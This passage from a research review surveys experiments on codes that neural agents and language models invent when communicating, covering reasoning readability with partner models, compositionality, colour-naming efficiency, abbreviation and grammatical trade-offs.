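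Both models were versions of Llama-2-7B working on GSM8K. The stronger one had learned from the dataset's solutions, and 99% of its answers used their notation, which puts calculations in double angle brackets. The weaker one didn't use it. Within 20 training updates, the notation had disappeared from the stronger model's answers. In a control run with the same reinforcement learning but no partner, it still appeared in 99% of answers.

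At that point, the stronger model's accuracy had fallen from 39% to 33%, still well above its partner's 24%. The stronger model lost more accuracy with further training, but the control run lost accuracy too (from 40% to 34%), so West and colleagues attribute the loss to their simple learning method, which ignored wrong answers. Variants that also learned from wrong answers and gave less weight to the partner's words avoided most of the loss.

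The stronger model adapts to whichever partner it has. When the weaker model wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the stronger one stopped writing in English within 50 to 80 updates. So the method keeps reasoning readable only if people can read the partner's language. The experiment also removed an existing habit instead of preventing drift over a long training run. West and colleagues suggest a changing pool of partners to make the writing more broadly readable, but they used only one at a time.

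Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, used several readers at once. A speaker model wrote its reasoning, and the researchers cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three listener models from different families each continued from every cut. The speaker earned a point whenever a listener reached the speaker's answer, even if that answer was wrong, up to nine points. Because this reward alone reduced accuracy, the researchers added a separate stage of supervised training, with the loss computed only on the answers.

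The table averages four sets of reasoning problems for one speaker, Qwen3-14B. Another language model rated how easy the reasoning was to read.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Readability rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 93.2 |
| Reward for right answers | 54.0 | 91.1 |
| Reward for listeners' agreement | 48.1 | 94.7 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 93.2 |
| Listeners' agreement, then supervised answers | 53.0 | 94.1 |

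Rewarding right answers made the reasoning slightly less readable, as the theory of drift predicts, while rewarding agreement made it slightly more readable. The combined method kept most of the gain in accuracy. All the differences are small, and the ratings were high to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to fix reasoning that has already become strange.

Sivakumaran and colleagues also tested whether the variety of listeners mattered, by using three copies of the speaker's own model or a single listener chosen at random. Both changes made the speaker less likely to disclose that a hint in the question had changed its answer. Using a single listener also eliminated the gain in accuracy. They didn't measure readability in these tests, so it is unclear whether varied listeners keep reasoning more readable than one good listener would.

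Neither design matches the multitask training of Jacob and colleagues, in which several instructors with different tasks share an executor that is also learning. Developers also train ordinary reasoning models on many kinds of problem at once, such as mathematics, coding and logic for R1-Zero, but one model does all the writing. If it comes to misuse a word, it can carry the misuse from one task to the next. In the two-button equations, these errors add up across tasks instead of cancelling. A proper test would need separate writers for different kinds of problem and one reader that learns from all of them, and nobody appears to have tried this with reasoning text.

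## Which codes do agents invent when they start with no language?

When agents start with meaningless symbols, every perfect code earns the same reward, so the code they settle on depends on how they learn. In the two-button game, only their starting point matters. When objects have several properties, the choice also depends on how easy each code is to learn and how well it extends to objects the agents haven't seen.

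### Ambiguous messages and misread messages

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, show mathematically that a pair can fail for two separate reasons. In their game, a speaker (the instructor) sees an object $x$ and sends a message $m$ with probability $\pi(m \mid x)$. A listener (the executor) then gives each object a probability $\rho(x \mid m)$ of being the one the speaker saw. Both agents try to make the following loss as small as possible:

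$$L = -\sum_{x,\,m} p(x)\,\pi(m \mid x)\,\log_2 \rho(x \mid m)$$

The loss is small when the listener gives the right object a high probability. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and the loss is one bit when the listener must guess between two equally likely objects.

For any given speaker, Bayes' rule determines the best possible listener:

$$\rho^*(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\,\pi(m \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\pi(m \mid x')}$$

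This ideal listener knows exactly how the speaker uses each message. To compare it with the actual listener, write $\log \rho$ as $\log \rho^* - \log(\rho^*/\rho)$ and substitute this into the loss. The sum splits into two parts:

$$L = H(X \mid M) + \sum_m \pi(m)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)$$

Here $\pi(m)$ is how often the speaker sends $m$ overall. The first part, the *information loss*, is the uncertainty about the object that even the ideal listener has. It is zero if no two objects share a message. The second part, the *co-adaptation loss*, is the KL divergence between the ideal listener and the actual one. It is zero if the listener interprets every message exactly as the speaker uses it.

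Suppose there are four equally likely objects: a circle, a triangle, a square and a star. The speaker has two messages and sends A for the circle or the triangle, and B for the square or the star. On hearing A, the ideal listener gives the circle and the triangle a probability of ½ each, so the loss is 1 bit. Suppose the actual listener instead gives the circle ¾ and the triangle ¼, and on hearing B gives the square ¾ and the star ¼. The loss is now $\log_2 \tfrac{4}{3} = 0.415$ bits for a circle or a square and 2 bits for a triangle or a star, an average of 1.21 bits. Of this, 1 bit comes from the ambiguity of the messages and 0.21 bits from the listener misreading them.

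A pair that uses a different message for each of the four objects has no ambiguity. But if the listener hasn't learned the code and gives every object a probability of ¼, the loss is 0 + 2 bits, which is worse.

The listener can reduce only the misreading. In the first pair, it can remove 0.21 bits by learning to divide its guesses evenly between the two objects, but one bit remains until the speaker stops using the same message for both. The speaker affects the ambiguity as well as the misreading, so it gains by being unambiguous and by using messages that its listener already reads correctly.

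### Codes that work for new objects

With an ideal listener, any code that gives each object its own message would work equally well. A real listener has to learn the code from examples, and regular codes are easier to learn. Rita and colleagues tested how much this matters using one million objects, which varied in six attributes with ten possible values each. They trained the agents on 4,000 of these objects. Messages could contain up to ten symbols from a set of ten, which was more than enough to give every object its own message.

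To measure the two losses separately, the researchers froze the speaker and trained a new listener to perform as well as possible. The new listener's remaining loss was the information loss, and any extra loss for the speaker's usual listener was the co-adaptation loss. The information loss soon fell to about zero for both familiar and new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The speaker's messages were unambiguous, but its usual listener had memorised what they meant for the 4,000 training objects.

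Removing the co-adaptation loss from the speaker's objective cut success on new objects by 15 points. The need to be understood pushes the speaker towards a code that extends to new objects, as long as the listener hasn't just memorised the training examples. Rita and colleagues therefore replaced the listener with a new one after every update to the speaker, and trained each one until it stopped improving on a separate set of objects.

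| Training of the listener | Success on new objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, as in most earlier work | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Continuous, with the best standard methods against overfitting | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| New listener each time, stopped early | 0.95 | 0.39 |

Success is the share of attributes that a newly trained listener gets right, so guessing would score 0.10. If errors on different attributes were independent, a listener scoring 0.95 would get about 74% of new objects entirely right, and one scoring 0.58 would get about 4%.

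*Topographic similarity* measures whether similar objects get similar messages. For many pairs of objects, the researchers count how many attributes differ and how many edits would turn one object's message into the other's, then calculate the rank correlation between the two counts. A code that assigns messages to objects at random scores about zero. The best invented code scored 0.39, so it was only partly regular. A code with one symbol for each attribute, always in the same order, would score well above that.

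The gains also appeared in a game with photographs, mainly when data were scarce. When agents trained on 1% of a collection of celebrity faces, success on new pictures rose from 0.39 to 0.69. With the whole collection, it rose only from 0.94 to 0.97. However, topographic similarity didn't rise with success, so those codes either had structure that the measure doesn't capture or had none.

Replacing listeners is also central to iterated learning. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) used it in a very different task. Speakers watched simulated videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing, and listeners had to say which of two balls was more elastic and which had more friction, properties that no single frame shows. Each message had two positions with five possible symbols in each, so one position could describe elasticity and the other friction.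 Roughly this division emerged in 54% of 80 runs when training regularly replaced the listeners, compared with 20% without replacement. It emerged in all 80 runs when four speakers each watched only part of the footage.

Researchers call such codes *compositional* because the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. Compositional codes should help with new combinations, but in Kaszyński's basic version they helped only slightly. Runs with compositional codes got 79.3% of comparisons right for unseen combinations of the two properties, compared with 75.9% for the other runs.

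### Pictures of nothing

Agents rewarded for identifying objects often find an easier way to succeed than naming them. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2017 game in which a speaker sees two photographs, such as a dog and a car, and sends one symbol to tell the listener which one is the target. The photographs came from about 500 categories, and the agents learned to play well. Their symbols could be mistaken for words like "dog" or "animal".

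Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the experiment in 2018 and then tested the trained agents on blobs of random noise. The agents did nearly as well as they had on photographs, so the symbols can't have been names for kinds of object. The agents were probably comparing shallow visual properties of the two images. Two symbols could be enough for that, such as one for "the brighter picture" and one for "the darker picture".

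Some invented codes resemble a vocabulary. When Havrylov and Titov let speakers send several symbols, one agent's message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, in which the first symbol marked food, the second baked food and the third pizza. But invented codes are often only as regular as the task requires. In a game about matching fruit with tools, agents took turns describing the fruit and the tools, and each agent developed a different code for each role. The reward depended on choosing a good tool, and keeping two codes did not reduce it.

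### As little information as the task allows

Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, measured how much unnecessary information agents put into their messages. In one game, the speaker sees a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, and sends one of 1,024 symbols. The listener already knows some of the digits and has to produce all eight. If the listener knows five, the speaker could communicate the whole number, which takes 8 bits of information, or only the three missing digits, which takes 3.

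Pairs that learned the game sent close to the minimum information the listener needed. The messages carried more information when the listener lacked more digits, even though the speaker saw the same thing each time. In a game with images of two handwritten digits, the messages likewise carried more information when the listener had to sort the hundred possible pairs into more classes. With few classes, the speakers worked out the class themselves and sent little more than that.

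Some speakers started with messages that carried more information than necessary, and the amount fell towards the minimum during training, so the agents weren't simply failing to discover richer codes. Other speakers started with messages that carried too little information, and the amount rose. Kharitonov and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the difficulty of coordinating, because both agents have to agree on every extra distinction. Human languages show a similar tendency. Most distinguish grandmothers from grandfathers, but few have separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother.

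The pattern did not hold when the listener already knew all eight digits, because the speaker's messages carried far more information than the zero bits required. Shuffling the messages between rounds did not change the success rate, which showed that the listener was ignoring them. The reward therefore had no influence on what they contained.

### When every message is the same

A simple code may be easier to coordinate on, but training can also produce one that is too simple. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) gave a speaker a few worked examples of a rule for transforming a coloured grid, such as a rotation followed by a change of colours. The speaker sent eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 to an executor, which hadn't seen the examples and had to apply the rule to a new grid. Capone tested the pair on three-step rules that did not appear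 in training, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole grid was right.

| How the speaker learned | Success on new three-step rules (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward only, all rules from the start | 2.3 |
| Reward only, single steps first, then pairs, then triples | 15.8 |
| Reward plus a bonus for messages that depend on the examples | 15.0 |
| The executor's error signal, all three orders of training | 18.4 to 19.3 |

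In the first row, the speaker sent nearly the same message whatever it saw. This is complete pooling, and as in the two-button game, neither agent gains by changing on its own. The executor interprets the message as well as anyone could, so nearly all the loss in the decomposition above is ambiguity, which only the speaker can reduce.

Starting with single steps helped because a pair that faces only a few dozen simple rules does measurably worse if it always sends the same message. The bonus in the third row rewards informative messages directly. Varying the messages wasn't enough. A different reward, which counted only the parts of the grid that the rule changed, doubled the number of different messages, but these still carried little information about the rule, and the success rate was 1.9%. Across 50 runs trained on reward, success closely tracked how often one could work out the rule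 from the message (a rank correlation of 0.92).

Capone couldn't predict which sets of rules would lead to this collapse. It never happened with a second set of seventeen operations. Four plausible explanations, including the number of operations and how easy they were to confuse, all failed. In a small trial with two copies of a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reward training collapsed in every run, even when the steps came in order. The bonus led to informative messages in seven of eight cases, but the models still solved only 6% to 8% of new rules.

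In the same paper, a re-analysis of an experiment with people found something similar. Each participant learned an artificial language for 27 meanings from the previous participant's answers. Within ten generations, the 27 different words fell to between two and five. When the experimenters removed duplicate words from what each new participant learned, about 16 remained. The participants were not trying to communicate, so the mechanism differs, but in both cases the code lost distinctions because nothing preserved them.

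The last row of Capone's table shows that the learning signal can change the code even when the goal stays the same. From a reward, the speaker learns only whether the whole message worked. If the executor's error signal passes back through the symbols, the speaker also learns how each symbol should change. On a larger collection of 239 kinds of puzzle, speakers trained on reward used only about 50 messages and used them consistently, like a small set of labels shared among many rules. Speakers trained on the error signal rarely gave the same rule the same message twice, but their messages for each rule resembled one another. A simple decoder that matched each message to the most similar known one identified the kind of puzzle 42% of the time for speakers trained on the error signal and 9% of the time for those trained on reward.

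### Long words for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, looked for this pattern in a game with 1,000 inputs whose frequencies were as uneven as those of words. The most common input came up 13% of the time, and the rarest a thousandth as often. The speaker could send up to 30 symbols, and the listener had to identify the input from the message.

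The pairs that learned to communicate gave the most common inputs the longest messages, whereas people tend to use shorter words for common things. Almost all the pairs' messages were close to the maximum length. This is compatible with the finding that codes carry little unnecessary information, because a message can be long without carrying much information. Many of the messages consisted largely of one repeated symbol.

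Chaabouni and colleagues traced the preference for long messages to the listener. Untrained speakers showed no such preference, since their messages were no longer than random typing would produce. But the long messages of trained speakers put untrained listeners into internal states that were further apart than those produced by English words, random strings or the shortest possible code. A speaker that sends long messages is therefore easier to understand from the start, and common inputs presumably get the longest ones because mistakes on them hurt the pair's performance most. The paper also cites an experiment in which people preferred longer words when using them took no extra effort.

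The researchers then added a small cost for each symbol to the speaker's loss. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average length, weighted by how often each message was needed, changed as follows:

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Agents, no cost for length | 29.4 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Agents, with a cost for each symbol | 7.2 |
| The 1,000 commonest English words | 3.7 |
| The shortest possible code | 2.3 |

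When long messages were penalized, agents used short messages for common inputs, as human languages do. But fewer pairs learned to communicate, and none did when the penalty was too high. Agents need to be able to send long, easily distinguished messages while they are still working out a code.

### What makes a code compositional

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues trained two agents to play a question-and-answer game. The agents succeeded on every training object, with codes that no person would have designed. The game has 64 objects, which differ in colour, style and shape, with four possible values for each. One agent has to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, but can't see the object. The other sees the object but doesn't know which attributes matter. They exchange two questions and two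 answers, each a single symbol.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Success on new objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6 |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5 |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4 |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, so it had no pair for new objects.

The agents did not develop a human-like code in the second version, though it seemed ideal for one, with a question for each attribute and an answer for each of the twelve values. Instead, the questioner used its first symbol to indicate both attributes, and the answerer used its two symbols together to identify one of the sixteen possible combinations. The same symbol meant different things in different rounds and for different questions.

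In the third version, the answerer had only four symbols and no memory, so it could no longer tell the first round from the second. Each question symbol came to stand for one attribute, and each answer symbol for one value of the attribute the questioner had asked about. Kottur and colleagues conclude that a code like this appears only when the agents have few alternatives. Their test set held only about 13 objects. The third version shrank the vocabulary and removed the memory at the same time, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

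Rita and colleagues offer a partial counterexample, because their agents had ten billion possible messages for a million objects and still developed more regular codes when the listener didn't overfit. Limiting the channel or replacing the listener can prevent memorising. *CtD* (2026) proposes a third method, after observing that discrete symbols alone don't produce compositional codes. Its agents first play games in which one message has to pick out several targets, which teaches them to break complex objects into basic concepts. They then learn to combine these concepts to describe new objects, and on some datasets they do so perfectly.

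### Searching for the most human-like code

Boldt and Mortensen (2025) argue in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* that the tiny vocabularies in most of these experiments limit how human-like an invented language can be. They tuned an ordinary signalling game over more than a thousand trials, varying vocabulary size, message length, number of attributes and learning rate, among other things.

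Researchers scored each language by training a small language model on 15 million symbols of the agents' messages, then on a little human text, and measuring how well it predicted more of that text. A language that shares useful patterns with human languages should give the model a head start. The best invented languages gave a better start than every earlier invented language in the comparison and than a sample of Hindi, though Hindi was an outlier among the human samples. They fell well short of Mandarin, French and Arabic.

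The best settings allowed about 10,000 different symbols, and the agents used around 1,000 of them. Only one of eight earlier systems that Boldt and Mortensen surveyed used more than 70 symbols. Richer tasks, longer messages and longer training also helped. Languages with more varied symbols tended to score better, but optimising directly for variety produced worse languages than optimising for the score.

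This advice doesn't contradict Kottur and colleagues, whose agents did best with four answer symbols, because the two papers measure different things. Kottur and colleagues ask whether each symbol has a stable meaning. The language-model test uses only the messages, not what they refer to, so a language could do well on it without a single stable word. Even the best languages clearly differ from human ones, since the agents always used the full length available, as they did in the experiment on abbreviation, and the frequencies of their symbols didn't follow the pattern of human words.

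### Language models that agree on new signals

Large language models can also invent codes without changing their parameters, by reading a record of earlier rounds and reasoning about what a signal probably meant. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4 mini played 200 rounds with eight objects, each red or blue, circle or square, and small or large. In each round, the sender saw four of the objects and signalled which was the target, using a short string of letters with no agreed meaning. Both agents then learned the right answer. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

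Every agent could see the last 20 rounds. Some could also keep a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after each round. The table shows average success over the last 50 rounds.

| Possible messages | Recent rounds only | Recent rounds and notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Agents without a notebook did worse when there were many possible messages, because the 20 rounds they saw contained little evidence about any one message. Showing the agents 40 rounds didn't help. Agents with a notebook could write down what they had worked out, and in one run with 64 messages they succeeded 94% of the time while seeing only the last 10 rounds.

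The form of the notes also mattered. In a separate comparison with 27 possible messages, agents that kept a list of ten entries and edited one at a time did worse (0.53) than agents with no notes (0.66), because outdated entries piled up. Agents did best (0.83) with a public table of successful signals that the game compiled for them, though they then hardly had to form a convention themselves. The free-form notebook gave no advantage with this many messages (0.65).

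The runs with eight messages for eight objects either went fairly well or got stuck, although some theories suggest that having just enough messages for a perfect code should encourage structure. If the sender uses one message for two objects early on, only one unused message remains, and both agents have to discover it and agree on what it means. This resembles the partial-pooling trap, which is easier to escape with spare messages.

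The codes were mostly lookup tables with a separate entry for each object, and few had a letter for each property. Some senders also reassigned a message partway through, which made the receiver's notes wrong. These results come from one model and mostly from one to three runs per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The instructions also told the senders to reuse codes and to give different objects different ones. Agents trained from scratch get no such instructions and have to learn these practices through the reward.

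Two copies of one model may also find it easy to guess each other's choices. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, used two different models, GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. Each object was a string of four letters from a set of eight, and each message was a string of twelve symbols from a set of two. The receiver chose among eight candidate objects. After batches of rounds, a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each agent's instructions using only that agent's own record.

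On objects the pair had never played with, success reached 0.906, compared with 0.125 for guessing. A fairer comparison is 0.589, which a receiver could reach without knowing the code. Repeated letters produce repeated blocks of symbols, which rule out many candidates. The pair needed memory to build the code, but not to use it afterwards. When they had memory during play, the rewritten instructions worked just as well after the researchers removed it. Without memory during play, success reached only 0.451, and the receiver's instructions came to include a warning against assuming any fixed code.

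Both sets of instructions ended up describing the same code in plain English. It numbers the eight letters in the order of the game's alphabet and writes each number as three binary digits. With so many possible codes, two learners with separate records would be unlikely to choose the same one by chance. The receiver's record of successes helped, but this code is also the obvious choice for a model that knows about binary numbers, and the same model rewrote both sets of instructions. The code worked somewhat like noon at Grand Central Station as a time and place to meet, because it stood out to both sides.

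A harder version had 216 objects, each made of three letters from a set of six, and only 256 messages, which left no room for a separate block for each letter. The natural solution is to read the three letters as a number in base six and write it in binary. With the original method, success was at most 0.112, compared with 0.05 for guessing. The receiver reached 0.968 success when the researchers gave it the rule, but it couldn't work the rule out itself because its memory of 19 rounds held only about one success on average. The sender kept drifting into codes that used one message for several objects.

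To reduce ambiguity, the researchers penalised the sender for reusing messages. To help the receiver interpret messages correctly, they made its memory discard failures before successes. These changes match the two parts of the loss in the decomposition by Rita and colleagues, although the method uses no gradients. The researchers also let the sender settle on a code before adapting the receiver. Even so, the sender found a good rule in only four of seven attempts, and one in ten receivers paired with such a sender learned the whole rule. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the receiver's instructions instead, all four attempts succeeded, averaging 0.873. The experiments do not show how much of the structure in these codes comes from playing the game and how much from what the models already knew.

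## How do the task, the cost of talking and conflicting interests change the code?

In most of the games described so far, agents earned their reward by identifying an object. Rewarding a different task changes which distinctions are useful to communicate. For example, agents need a way to signal ripeness if they have to pick ripe apples, but not if they only have to count apples. The best measurements of this effect come from colour, because linguists have recorded how speakers of many languages divide the same range of colours into named categories.

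### The trade-off behind colour words

A language with a word for every shade would be precise but unwieldy, and one with a single word for all of them would be simple but useless. The *information bottleneck* is a mathematical framework that measures both considerations in bits. A speaker has a meaning $M$ in mind, which spreads probability over one shade and others like it, and chooses a word $W$. The *complexity* of the naming system, $I(M;W)$, is how much information the word gives about the speaker's meaning. Its *accuracy*, $I(U;W)$, is how much information the word gives about the colour $U$ itself. The best system makes

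$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(U;W)$$

as small as possible, where $\beta$ is the weight on accuracy.

Suppose there are four equally common shades: dark red, light red, dark blue and light blue. The speaker is sure of the hue but unsure of the lightness, so its meaning gives 60% probability to the shade it saw and 40% to the other shade of the same hue.

| Words in the language | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
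|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 |
| "Dark" and "light" | 1 | 0.03 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.03 |

"Dark" and "light" are as complex as "red" and "blue" but give the listener almost no information, because the speaker is unsure about lightness. Giving each shade its own word doubles the complexity and adds very little accuracy, so it is better than "red" and "blue" only if $\beta$ is above about 34. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, no system is better than a single word, because accuracy never exceeds complexity.

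Each $\beta$ has a best system, and these systems form a curve that marks the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. Fieldworkers for the World Color Survey asked speakers of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 coloured chips. According to Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, these languages lie close to the curve, in a short stretch near its simple end where $\beta$ is between 1 and 1.14. The framework doesn't explain why they cluster there, since a language with hundreds of colour words could also lie on the curve.

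### Colour words that agents learn from reward

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, tested what code agents would learn when trained on reward. A sender saw one of the 330 colour chips, with some random noise added to its colour, and sent one of 50 possible words. A receiver guessed the chip. The pair earned one point for the right chip and less the further the guess was from it. A guess 26 units away earned half a point, on a scale where black and white are 100 units apart.

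Nothing in the reward limited the number of words, but the pairs used only 3 to 11. They used fewer when the researchers added more noise to the colours or to the messages. Kågebäck and colleagues suggest that people who mostly talk about natural objects may likewise gain little from very exact colour words, because a tree, for example, varies in colour over the year.

For a given number of words, the agents communicated about as efficiently as the human languages did, but their colour categories only partly resembled human ones. On a similarity score that is 0 for unrelated colour maps and 1 for identical ones, human languages with the same number of words averaged 0.45 to 0.72 with one another, while the agents' maps averaged 0.17 to 0.32 with human ones. Agents with few words also failed to separate light from dark, as human languages with few colour words usually do.

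Chaabouni and colleagues had a speaker name a target colour for a listener, who saw the target and one other colour and had to pick the target. The speaker could use any of 1,024 words, more than enough to give each colour chip its own. The researchers required the agents to distinguish colours more finely by allowing the other colour to be closer to the target. They then compared the agents' codes with the simplest perfect codes they could find by grouping similar colours together.

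| Minimum distance between the two colours (percentile of all pairs) | Complexity of the simplest perfect code (bits) | Complexity of the best agents' code (bits) | Best agents' success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 5.39 | 2.50 | 95.5 |
| 50th | 3.75 | 2.68 | 98.8 |
| 80th | 3.12 | 2.24 | 98.8 |

The agents' codes were about as efficient as human languages. Complexity tended to rise gradually with the need for precision, but it didn't differ significantly between any two levels of need. Across all the games it ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, roughly what two to seven equally common words with sharp boundaries would give. A separate word for every chip would take 8.4 bits. The agents gave up some reward by using such simple codes, so the demands of the task can't fully explain why the codes were so simple.

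Chaabouni and colleagues traced much of the simplicity to the use of separate words. When they let the speaker send blends of words during training, the codes became more complex, and with the strongest blending they also became less efficient. This fits the earlier finding that agents send little more information than the listener needs. The researchers analysed only pairs that succeeded at least 95% of the time, which excluded codes too simple for the task.

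In these two studies, agents trained only for success came close to the human level of efficiency. That result looks fairly robust, since the studies used different games, rewards and sources of variation. The boundaries between the categories depend much more on the training than efficiency does. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) kept the reward of Kågebäck and colleagues but replaced both agents every generation. Each new speaker first learned from colours that the previous speaker had named, then played the game. This combination produced efficient codes that were closer to human ones than the codes produced by play alone.

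Designers can also control the code's complexity directly. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) added a penalty on complexity to the training objective and raised it gradually. As the penalty rose, the agents merged categories such as "yellow" and "orange". The researchers had to vary the penalty to match the colour terms of different human languages.

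Many maps are about equally efficient, so efficiency alone can't make a colour word keep its human meaning. This may partly explain why, in an earlier experiment, agents that started with English colour names moved away from the human meanings when they trained on reward.

### Talking about kinds of things

Agents in ordinary signalling games can often succeed without learning anything like a category. In one case, agents that seemed to be naming animals were actually comparing shallow features of pictures. If the target is a red triangle in the top left corner, a message meaning "top left" works as well as one meaning "red triangle".

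Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, changed the goal so that this shortcut fails. In their *set reference* game, a teacher has to pick out a whole group of objects that belong to one concept, such as red triangles of different sizes and in different places. "Top left" describes only one of them, so it is no longer enough. In their *concept* game, the teacher and the student also see different examples, so describing a particular picture doesn't help the student. These games were harder than the ordinary one, but by several measures they led to more systematic and interpretable languages.

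*Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (2022) varied how general the message had to be. In some rounds the sender had to communicate something as specific as an object with a certain colour, style and shape, and in others something as broad as a colour. Although nothing rewarded a regular code, the agents could handle new concepts, and having to talk at different levels of generality helped compositional codes emerge. Both papers found that agents develop more systematic codes when the goal is about categories, but both used artificial tasks in which the researchers had defined the categories in advance.

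### Rewards for using objects

People usually name things so that they can do something with them. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) based the fruit-and-tools game in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, described in the previous section, on this idea, so neither agent is rewarded for being understood. One agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, such as a knife and a spoon. They take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both score a point if it is the better tool for that fruit. Which tool is better depends on properties of the fruit and the tools, such as "has a pit" or "has a blade".

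| | No messages (%) | With messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without memory | 84.8 | 96.9 |
| Agents with memory | 88.5 | 97.4 |

Guessing would score about 50%. Agents that couldn't send messages did much better because some tools are more useful than others whatever the fruit, and the agent with the tools learned to choose those. So communication could add only the last 9 to 12 points. Still, in 78% to 88% of games, each agent sent at least one message that changed what the other did next. The agent with the fruit had more influence on its partner than its partner had on it, because the agent with the tools usually made the choice and needed to know about the fruit.

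Reward helps agents much less in building a code when they must carry out a long series of actions. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, put a speaker and a listener in a grid world where the missions were to collect blocks, paint them, or bring them to a drop zone. The speaker sent one message at the start, which had to convey the mission, the colour and the number of blocks. A listener that doesn't understand the message almost never completes a mission by chance, whereas a listener that picks one of two pictures is right half the time by guessing.

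Ordinary policy gradient training failed in this world. Early on, the speaker sent different messages in similar situations, so the listener couldn't learn what they meant. Bogin and colleagues changed the speaker to send the same message in similar situations from the start, while still letting the reward change the meanings. Pairs then learned much more successfully, and the meaning of their symbols depended less on context. Both training methods used the same reward, so on a harder task the reward can fail to produce a usable code unless something else makes the messages consistent.

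### Word order or case marking

A goal can also affect grammar. Languages show who did what to whom mainly in two ways. English relies on word order, so "Tom chases Jerry" and "Jerry chases Tom" mean different things. Russian and Turkish use *case marking*, in which an ending on the noun shows its role. Languages with more case marking, like these two, tend to have freer word order.

*Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2023) tested whether this pattern could arise from the need to be understood. Pairs of agents learned one of two tiny artificial languages. In both, the verb came last and two thirds of sentences had a marker after the object. In the first, the subject always came before the object, so the marker was redundant. In the second, the two orders were equally likely, so "Tom Jerry chase" without a marker could mean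 that either one was chasing the other.

When the agents only copied examples, they reproduced the proportions in the data almost exactly. They then trained on reward in a task where the speaker described an event and the listener had to work out who did what. Pairs with the first language began to drop the redundant marker, and 17 of 20 pairs ended up with shorter sentences. In an earlier experiment, 14 of 20 human learners also ended up with shorter sentences.

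Pairs with the second language improved it in different ways. On events they hadn't trained on, the listener's success rose from 38.7% after copying to 61.5%. Fourteen of the 20 pairs came to prefer putting the object first, two preferred the subject first, and four had no clear preference. The next table compares three of these pairs on how many words they used and how much uncertainty an unmarked sentence left about the roles. The starting language averages 3.67 words per sentence, and a third of its sentences leave one bit of uncertainty, for an average of 0.33 bits.

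| | Words per sentence | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting language | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| One fixed order, nearly always marked | 3.91 | 0.08 |
| Few markers, no dominant order | 3.19 | 0.77 |
| Mostly subject first, markers kept mainly for the other order | 3.39 | 0.09 |

Only the pair in the last row made its language both shorter and clearer. Most other pairs improved on one measure and got worse on the other, and none got worse on both. People who learned the flexible language tended to keep both orders and use the marker more, while most agents settled on one order and used the marker somewhat less.

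Earlier simulations, in which agents copied one another without having to communicate, did not produce the trade-off between word order and marking. The need to be understood therefore seems to matter, though this is one experiment with very small languages, and communication between most pairs broke down late in training. The agents moved towards shorter sentences even though Lian and colleagues never rewarded short ones. The shift probably depends on starting with a language that already works, because agents that invent codes from nothing have tended to send the longest messages they can when long messages aren't penalized.

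### When talking uses up time

Most signalling games give the agents no reason to be brief. *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of discouraging messages. A speaker that could see a whole maze guided a listener that could see at most the three squares in front of it. Both earned a point if the listener reached the target within 100 steps. The main maze had two junctions, and the shortest route took nine moves.

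When messages carried no penalty, the pairs learned to solve the maze, and the speaker sent a message at every step. The researchers then penalized the speaker by a fixed amount for each message. The pairs that succeeded sent fewer messages, but very few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably, because the speakers stopped sending messages before they had worked out a code. With a penalty that started at zero and rose as the pair improved, nearly all pairs learned, but by then they had got into the habit of sending many messages and hardly cut back.

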